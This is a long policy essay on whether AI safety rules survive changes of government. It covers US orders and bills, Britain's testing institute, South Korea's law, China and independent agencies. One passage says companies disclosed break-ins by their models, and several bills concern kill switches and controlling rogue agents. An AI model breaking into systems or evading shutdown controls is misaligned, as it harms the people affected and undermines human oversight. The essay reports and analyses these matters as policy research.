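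Whether an order is revoked also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders with results that are hard to reverse, such as selling land or releasing secret documents, from those that a successor can simply stop enforcing. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of the hard-to-reverse orders and 30 per cent of the others. Hard-to-reverse orders were the majority until the early 1950s, but have been only about one in five since Reagan.

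AI safety policy tends to use the kind of order that presidents revoke most often, such as a duty to report test results, which is easy to stop enforcing. But some of the harm the policy is meant to prevent is permanent, because releasing an open-weight model is as hard to undo as declassifying a document.

The worst pattern for AI testing rules would be the one that American foreign aid policy has followed on abortion. Reagan barred aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions, Clinton lifted the ban, Bush restored it, Obama lifted it, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden ended it. If a testing rule came and went like this, a developer could time its riskiest releases for periods when the rule was not in force.

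*Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that an executive order can last if it strengthens the groups that want it, which then weaken the opposition. For example, an order that required outside audits would create auditing firms that depend on that work and would lobby against repeal. Biden's order probably didn't last long enough, or require enough of outsiders, to build up such a group.

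Policies that Congress has approved can be reversed too. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to end or shrink when the partisan make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, David Lewis (2002) found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created after 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that political turnover was among the main causes. CAISI has so far survived one change of president, but because a commerce secretary set it up, a later one could close it.

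### Why would a party tie its own hands?

Policy insulation means designing a law or institution so that the next government cannot easily change it. The political scientist Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that a group in power knows it may lose that power, so it writes its wishes into detailed rules that opponents will find hard to change.

Moe also thought that insulation makes government work worse, because the rules that bind opponents also stop the group's own officials from adapting. Opponents whose votes the group needs may insist on further restrictions, some meant to make an agency fail. Rigidity would seriously harm AI policy. If a statute had fixed Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, Congress would have had to pass another law to lower it whenever developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

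In Rui de Figueiredo's model (*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, 2002), the groups with the most reason to accept these costs are those that expect to be out of power most of the time. A group that expects to keep winning can leave policy flexible and change it as it likes.

A simpler model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the party in power can either impose the policy it wants or pass a lasting compromise. Its opponents will reverse the imposed policy when they govern, so that policy is worth 1 to the party in every term it governs and 0 in every other term. The compromise is worth *c* to it in every term. The party has a chance *p* of holding power in each later term, and it weights the next term at *d* relative to the current one.

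If the party imposes its policy, it gets 1 now and can expect *p* in each later term. With the weights included, the total is 1 + *pd* + *pd*² and so on, which adds up to 1 + *pd*/(1 − *d*). The compromise is worth *c* + *cd* + *cd*² and so on, or *c*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) shows that the party prefers the compromise when

*c* > (1 − *d*) + *dp*.

If *d* is 0.9, a party that has a 20 per cent chance of governing in each later term should accept any compromise worth more than 0.28. The threshold rises to 0.55 for a party with a 50 per cent chance and 0.82 for one with an 80 per cent chance.

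In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote rule means the opposition usually has to agree too. Without a deal, the opposition gets nothing this term and has a 1 − *p* chance of governing in each later term. It therefore accepts any compromise worth more than *d*(1 − *p*), which is 0.45 for evenly matched parties.

The two thresholds always add up to 1. If one party loses whatever the other gains, no compromise can leave both better off. A deal needs something both sides value, such as rules that companies can plan around or a lower risk of disaster.

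The parties' thresholds add up to 1 only if they agree about who is likely to win. If each party thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning in later terms, the governing party wants at least 0.64 and the opposition at least 0.54. These add up to 1.18, so both would agree to a law only if it created at least 0.18 of extra value. This is one reason to expect few deals just before an election.

### What the model leaves out

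The basic model's most serious omission is harm that a later government cannot undo. In the model, a party that loses power only has to wait for its next turn. Suppose instead that each term without a lasting safety law carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that makes every later term worthless to both parties, and that the compromise removes this risk. Without a deal, later terms now count for less because the parties may never reach them. The next term's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and each term after that has 0.81 times the weight of the one before.

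| Governing party's chance of power in each later term | Governing party's threshold | Opposition's threshold | Governing party's threshold with a 10% risk | Opposition's threshold with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The thresholds now add up to about 0.53, so evenly matched parties could both accept a law that each valued at only 0.4. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, and no real law would remove the whole risk. But the danger changes the parties' behaviour only if they believe in it. In September 2026 Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). For a party that puts the risk at zero, the first two columns still apply.

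The model also assumes a compromise is permanent, but a president who dislikes a safety statute can leave posts empty, ask for less money or decline to use powers the law makes optional. If the parties expect this, a compromise is worth less to them from the start.

Politicians may also value political conflict itself. A party that campaigns on AI safety loses a useful campaign issue when it shares credit for a law, and the model includes no compensation for that loss.

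Laws that are hard to repeal can also lock in mistakes. If Biden's executive order on AI had been a statute, the voters who elected Trump might have waited years for the repeal he had promised them. If AI testing had turned out to be useless, being able to reverse the order easily would have been an advantage.

### The fight over state laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, even though Republicans controlled both houses. The vote was the clearest sign that Congress won't settle AI policy on one side's terms. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the senators still disagreed on AI policy and agreed only that suppressing state law was the wrong answer at the time. The ban would have displaced state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules, so it offered almost nothing to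 anyone who wanted such rules.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed after resistance from both parties. In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which lets a Justice Department task force challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so opponents of state regulation, like supporters of AI testing, still want a statute and have only a president's order.

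In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework to replace many state rules. The framework would have let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Sen. Mark Warner's office called the proposal "short on substance" and recalled the 99 to 1 vote.

State laws make the opposition harder to satisfy. In the basic model, a party out of power gets nothing. But Democrats govern California and New York, so they keep some of the AI policy they want even when they lose in Washington. If that is worth 0.2 to them in each term out of power, their threshold in an evenly matched contest rises from 0.45 to 0.56. A federal bill that preempts state laws has to offer them enough to make up for the state policies they would lose.

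Trahan and Obernolte tried to write such a bill, the Great American AI Act. They released it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models, but the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have stayed in force.

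In return, the largest developers would have faced federal safety rules. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. It said states would lose other laws, including a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also opens with a subtitle on the federal testing centre, which until now has existed at the commerce secretary's discretion.

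The three-year limit was a sensible way to make a deal easier. Democrats would have risked their state laws for less than one presidential term, and both sides could have seen how the federal rules worked before deciding whether to renew. But the limit also gave AI companies only three years of certainty, and neither party could know who would control Congress when it expired. Safety groups attacked the preemption clause, and Trahan faced hostile advertisements over it.

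Procedure also slowed the draft. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to a different committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be combined for a vote in December.

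### Stopped by one senator

On 29 September 2026, Warner took the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 to the Senate floor (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger, Roll Call reported.

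Two months earlier, Warner had proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would have required government testing of the most advanced models but left incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). By September, several companies had disclosed break-ins by their models, and he wanted reporting to be mandatory.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Few major laws pass this way, and the bill did not yet have a number. Ted Cruz objected, so the Senate never voted on it. Warner could expect an objection, and forcing one put a Republican on record against AI safety rules five weeks before an election. He may also have thought this was the only chance left before senators went home to campaign.

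Cruz's own explanation was that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and that Congress shouldn't legislate in haste.

Loyalty to Trump doesn't explain the first objection well. Trump's appointee runs the Commerce Department, so the Republican was refusing a Democrat's attempt to give Trump's officials more power. Cruz was also working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz's demand on state laws is closer to his party's position, and it would have given AI companies something they had wanted for two years.

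Two weeks earlier, Republican Rand Paul of Kentucky had blocked a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy sought unanimous consent for the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced models sold in the United States. Paul objected that the mandate was too broad and could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

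The ordinary legislative route was going no better. In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited people close to the talks who said the bill from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not even introduce it before the election.

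Both parties had reasons to wait. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might "claim more ownership over the final product". They expected to win, and under the model, a party with rising prospects will ask for more. Republicans could rely on Trump, who was already making AI policy by executive order. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something that year, although the session had six months left.

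Partisanship is only part of the explanation, because a frontier safety law would have been hard to pass even if the parties had never divided over AI. Congress was reluctant to regulate the technology industry long before AI safety became a partisan issue. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, with little result, as the Associated Press noted. Some populist Republicans also refuse to back any bill that AI companies might count as a win.

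### The new Congress in January 2027

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses but will still be four votes short of 60 in the Senate.

The veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but until Trump's term ends in January 2029 they would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

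These are the main safety bills that sponsors could bring back or finish.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety information, incident reports and outside reviews; government power to suspend development in an imminent catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers must keep a way to shut down advanced systems |
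| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Federal standards for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | An AI Safety Board with enforceable standards |
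| Catastrophic-risk bill | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), Thune (R) | Still under negotiation in September 2026 |

New committee chairs will make a difference to AI safety bills. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on Hawley's bill since 29 September 2025, when it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Cantwell is in line to replace him. According to the National Law Review, she has called for enforceable standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, so bills like Hawley's should at least get a hearing under her.

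Democrats still have to agree among themselves. Some want technical standards, while others want AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. A bill with all of these measures would probably lose the Republican votes it needs.

The landslide may not have made a lasting law more likely. Republicans now have less reason to think they will keep power, so they should accept less in a compromise, and according to the National Law Review, a poor result could make them reconsider their resistance. But Democrats are more confident and will ask for more. In the model, an election that changes both parties' odds by the same amount changes the terms of a deal without making one easier to reach. A lasting law would also require more Republicans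 to believe that the danger is real or that companies need settled rules.

The obvious trade is for Democrats to offer Trump a limited version of the preemption he wants in return for compulsory testing. They have less need to offer it now, since a Democratic Congress can leave the state laws in place. The outgoing Congress could still attach preemption to a bill that has to pass, such as the one needed to fund the government after 11 December 2026. Jones Walker warned that preemption language tends to reappear this way after it fails as a separate bill.

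A crisis could quickly bring the parties together on AI safety. The Associated Press noted that congressional Democrats acted with a Republican president during the 2008 financial crisis and with Trump's first administration during the pandemic. But laws written in a panic have their own faults, and a disaster large enough to unite Congress may do damage that a law can't repair.

Without a crisis, Democrats will probably get more from hearings and spending bills than from a major statute. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they can back such requests with subpoenas. Democrats could also make part of the Commerce Department's funding conditional on CAISI publishing its test results again. Trump would have to veto a whole spending bill to block that condition. But the condition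 would expire with the funding, so Democrats would have to win it again the following year.

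## Has the same thing happened in other countries?

Britain's AI testing institute has no more legal protection than its American counterpart, CAISI, but it has survived a change of governing party with its main work intact. South Korea's parties passed a national AI law together three weeks after the president declared martial law. China can show whether capture can happen without competing parties, since it has none.

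### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, included "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

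Kyle changed some of the institute's work as well as its name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Research on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks continued, and Ian Hogarth, the chair since Sunak's time, stayed on. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which was true of most of it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the defence partnership as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

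American pressure is a more plausible explanation for these changes than party interest. Bias in AI worries the left more than the right, so a Labour minister trying to please his own side would probably have kept it in the institute's remit. Kyle spoke three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But nobody has documented an American request, and Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start.

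The parties have been unusually willing to share credit. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), the Labour minister Lord Leong gave "credit to the previous Government" for founding the institute, which by then had tested more than 30 frontier models. The Conservative Lord Colgrain called it part of his party's legacy and urged Labour to build on it.

The institute's legal basis is still weak, and a prime minister who can easily move it between departments could also close it. Asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, then moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery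 of government changes fact sheet*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the wider reorganisation a mistake because it split the old technology department's work among three departments.

Its funding is more secure for now. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

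Funding doesn't guarantee that the institute will have models to test, however, because developers share them voluntarily and most of the leading developers are American. In September 2026 the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute has outlasted two British prime ministers, but it could still lose much of its work if the US government restricted its access to American models.

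### Where the British parties stand

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), an appeal from within the party, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and proposed making the institute the regulator. The government's 2026 legislative programme still had no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

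Labour's backbenchers have gone further than its ministers. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Members of the Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The government rejected those powers, saying Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Sobel's bill had no government support either, and such bills rarely become law.

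Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The opposition parties don't divide clearly into supporters and opponents of safety rules. In the Lords debate, the Conservatives Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith wanted to prohibit superintelligence, while Lord Colgrain mainly wanted certainty for business and complained that Labour's promised regulation had stalled. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted binding legislation. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted the "hype" about human-level AI and worried more about society's dependence on vulnerable computer systems. *The Question the Machine Asks*, an opinion piece by Towler that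 favours the right-wing party Reform UK, describes the party's approach, set out by Danny Kruger, as national sovereignty supported by data centres and plentiful energy. These are individual views, and members of the Lords are freer than MPs to ignore their party.

Being in office seems to matter as much as party. Labour promised binding rules in opposition and postponed them in government. The Conservatives left AI to existing regulators when they governed, and now criticise Labour for not delivering the rules it promised. Some of these shifts would fail the sponsor test, though a Conservative could fairly say that the models have become much more dangerous since 2024.

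Burnham has since moved closer to his critics' position. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and called for an international agreement under which independent experts would check developers' work. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he also asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research by then.

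### South Korea's near-unanimous law

Clement-Jones told the Lords that Britain lagged behind South Korea, which already had an AI Basic Act. South Korea's National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days earlier for declaring martial law, and it impeached the acting president the day after passing the act. Hostility between the parties evidently didn't prevent them from agreeing on an AI law.

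The law was easier to agree on because it offers industry a lot of support and carries small penalties. Legislators combined 19 earlier bills into a law that promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it, with support for research, data centres and small companies. Developers of the most powerful models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is too small to matter much to a large company.

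Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party, Yoon's main opposition, won the presidency in June 2025. His government kept the law and brought it into force on schedule on 22 January 2026, but said it would not impose fines for at least a year, so that companies could prepare. It applied the duties on powerful models to those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Lee, who had made AI a central promise, also replaced Yoon's National AI Committee with a National AI Strategy Committee, which he chairs.

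The change of government was a fairly easy test for the law, because Lee's party had voted for it. The test would have been harder if one party had passed the law over the other's objections. Still, the near-unanimous vote probably helped protect the law, since neither party could campaign against it without attacking its own legislators.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The Basic Act allows the science minister to operate such an institute, so it has a statutory basis, unlike the British and American institutes. But the Act doesn't require the minister to operate one, so a minister who lost interest could let it decline.

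### China's single party

Chinese officials can use AI safety policy to protect the Communist Party's rule and raise its leaders' standing, even though they have no opposition party to beat in elections.

In March 2023 the Chinese Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct national policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology became the commission's working office and passed several of its responsibilities to other ministries. State media later identified Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the party's seven top leaders, as the commission's head. The reform formally put a party body above the ministry, although the party had always had final authority.

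The party's interest is explicit in the rules for public chatbots, which took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also require measures against discrimination and protect personal data. Under Carpenter and Moss's distinction this could be weak capture, because some of the rules protect users whether or not they also serve the party. But officials would have little reason to ban subversive content if the ban didn't protect the party.

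Chinese leaders also present both AI's achievements and its safety as their own work. Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative himself in October 2023. In February 2025, weeks after the start-up DeepSeek became famous abroad, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a televised meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs. That April, Xi told the party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and had to be safe, reliable and controllable. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and Xi then promoted it to other leaders. Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement by July 2026.

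All of this is on the public record, but disputes among the leaders are not. The reform shifted authority from the government to the party, and ministries with overlapping duties have an obvious reason to compete. These facts don't show that one faction is using AI safety against another, though they might lead an observer to guess that Xi created the commission to take power from the premier's government, or that safety officials and growth officials belong to rival camps. The commission's deliberations are secret, so outsiders can't apply the loyalty test by comparing how it treats allies and rivals.

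China shows that capture can happen without party competition. Its leaders may keep safety rules longer than elected governments do, but voters can't remove those leaders if the rules mainly serve the Communist Party.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is a much larger comparison that covers ordinary party politics. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, including those of Britain and the United States but not South Korea or China.

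The researchers used multilingual word lists to find 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI or automation with work. It also recorded whether each speaker described a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The model wasn't given the speaker's party, although this could sometimes have been inferred from the speech. Its judgements of relevance matched one researcher's hand coding on 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches, and a second researcher's on 85.8 per cent of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

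Chueri and Törnberg expected the main conflict to be over whether to enable AI or regulate it, and they were right. Earlier research on automation had suggested that politicians would argue mainly about compensating workers, but compensation made up only 2.3 per cent of the responses that speakers proposed. Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent.

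| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches with a clear view; opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Evenly split between regulating and enabling |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally often | Enabling and investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%; threat in about a third | Enabling and investment |

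The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that talk of national competition and falling behind suits these parties better than workplace regulation.

Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to see AI as an opportunity and favour enabling it, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. That fits Labour's caution about regulating AI in office, although the comparison can't show that taking office changes a party's views.

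The split between Republicans and Democrats in Congress is therefore less specific to America than it looks, at least on jobs. But the study covers labour, and the largest topic under regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36.1 per cent. Someone's position on jobs is a poor guide to their position on catastrophic risk. Conservatives in the study mostly wanted to enable AI at work, but Fairfax and Goldsmith want to prohibit superintelligence, and populist Republicans such as Hawley want compulsory testing. The study also measured what politicians said, which may differ from what they enacted.

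### What could explain the differences?

British and American policy look more alike when we compare the same measures in each country. Both countries kept a testing institute that relies on voluntary agreements, and both removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The most important measure the United States dropped was the legal duty to report test results, which Britain never imposed. British safety policy may have survived partly because it required so little of companies.

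Electoral systems don't explain much here. Britain's system usually gives one party a majority, so a new government can repeal almost anything, but Labour kept the institute. A government also needs a reason to reverse a policy, and Trump had one because he had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. Proportional systems might protect safety rules better, because parties that expect to govern in coalition have to keep one another's trust. None of the three countries tests that idea well, and Chueri and Törnberg didn't compare electoral systems.

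Britain's permanent civil service probably helped, since most officials stay when ministers change, while an American president fills about 4,000 posts. But CAISI also kept testing, so political appointments don't automatically end technical work.

Low public attention may have protected safety policy more than either. Few British voters were thinking about the institute in 2024, and South Koreans were watching an impeachment when their legislators passed the AI law. A party gains little by attacking a policy its voters have never heard of. In Britain, that protection is fading. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times judged that AI was "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July, but by December he had promised to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI's risks. His opponents now have more reason to attack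 the policy, though so far they have mostly asked for more of it. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, pressed him in September about Anthropic withholding its model from British testers, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported.

Comparing three countries can't settle which of these explanations is right, because the countries differ in too many ways, including how many frontier developers they have. British ministers mostly ask American companies to submit to testing, whereas an American president has to ask companies that employ his voters and fund his party's campaigns. We would learn more by following one country over time. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. If Burnham's party loses, the institute's survival would mean more than it did in 2024, because the new government would be keeping a policy that Burnham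 had made his own.

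## Could an independent agency keep AI safety policy out of party control?

Britain's testing institute has lasted because three prime ministers in turn chose to keep it. An independent agency should last even under a leader who wants to close it or run it for his party. Congress has created dozens of such agencies since 1887, but the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the main protection for one of them, and probably for most of the others. Congress can still protect how an agency tests AI models and whether it publishes the results, but it probably can't protect the officials who decide how to act on those results.

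### What makes an agency independent?

Congress usually combines several features, because each blocks a different kind of pressure. Most of the examples in the table come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

| Feature | Example | Pressure it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Several commissioners | The FTC has five seats | One loyal or frightened head changing policy alone |
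| Staggered fixed terms | Seven years at the FTC, fourteen at the Federal Reserve | A new president replacing everyone at once |
| Removal only for cause | Neglect of duty or misconduct, but not a disagreement over policy | Threats to fire members for how they vote |
| Limit on seats per party | No more than three of the FTC's five | One party deciding with nobody else in the room |
| Separate funding | The Federal Reserve lives on its own income | Budget cuts as punishment |
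| Published technical criteria | The legal standard of proof for new medicines | Favours for one company over another |

Suppose a president wants a five-member AI commission to approve a supporter's model that failed a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. Because the members' terms are staggered, he has appointed only two of them. He can't fire the others for voting no, and his allies in Congress can't cut off the commission's funding because it comes from company fees. If he wins over a third member, a commissioner from the other party can still publish a dissent showing that the model missed the pass mark.

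The features of an independent agency depend on one another. A seven-year term offers little protection if the president can end it at any time, and a commissioner who fears dismissal may not dissent. When Congress designed the FTC in 1914, a Senate committee thought it essential that the agency "should not be open to the suspicion of partisan direction", as the district court noted in *Slaughter v. Trump*.

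### What the Supreme Court decided

Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. In March 2025 he fired her and the commission's other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he didn't accuse them of any of these. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists.

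On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's commissioners from being fired without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies. An AI regulator that could fine a developer or block a release would almost certainly be using it too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

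The Federal Reserve kept its protection. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), released the same day, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave her in office while she challenges her removal. Roberts wrote that the founders had kept the first national banks free of presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve follows in their tradition.

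Congress can't easily use the Federal Reserve's exception for AI. In a footnote, Roberts warned that the Court was not endorsing new powers for the Federal Reserve that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need a precedent from the founding era to justify their independence. Testing AI models has no obvious precedent of that kind.

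### Which protections are left?

Most of the other features remain lawful, but some now have much less effect. If a president can fire an official at will, a fixed term only sets the latest date by which that official must leave. The limit on seats per party also remains in law, but Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) quotes Sotomayor's point that a president can evade it "simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party". By July the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had also fired Democrats from agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products.

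Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the federal energy commission, described other ways around the party limit in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*. A president can leave the other party's seats empty, or fill them with lifelong allies who register as independents just before he nominates them. Kelliher finds the Court's theory of presidential power attractive in principle, yet expects the ruling to politicise commissions and drive away qualified people. He sees one restraint, which applies when different parties hold the White House and the Senate, as they will from January 2027. The Senate can then refuse to confirm the president's nominees unless he also nominates its choices, though the president could still fire those appointees later.

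Congress could also require a quorum, or a large majority for important votes. On a commission split 3–2 between the parties, a four-vote rule would require the president's party to win over at least one member of the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists this among Congress's options but warns that it could make an agency slow or unable to act. Kelliher thinks a president might challenge such rules in court, and according to the National Law Review, the legality of party limits and staggered terms is also an open question.

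Separate funding and published criteria have fared better at the Supreme Court. In 2024 the Court upheld, 7–2, a law that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual budget. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, such as public notice before a new rule.

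The Court left room for bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature". A panel that tested AI models and reported to Congress but couldn't give orders might therefore be allowed members the president can't fire. But if the law forced companies to hand over their models, a court might see that as enforcement.

### Do independent agencies do better work?

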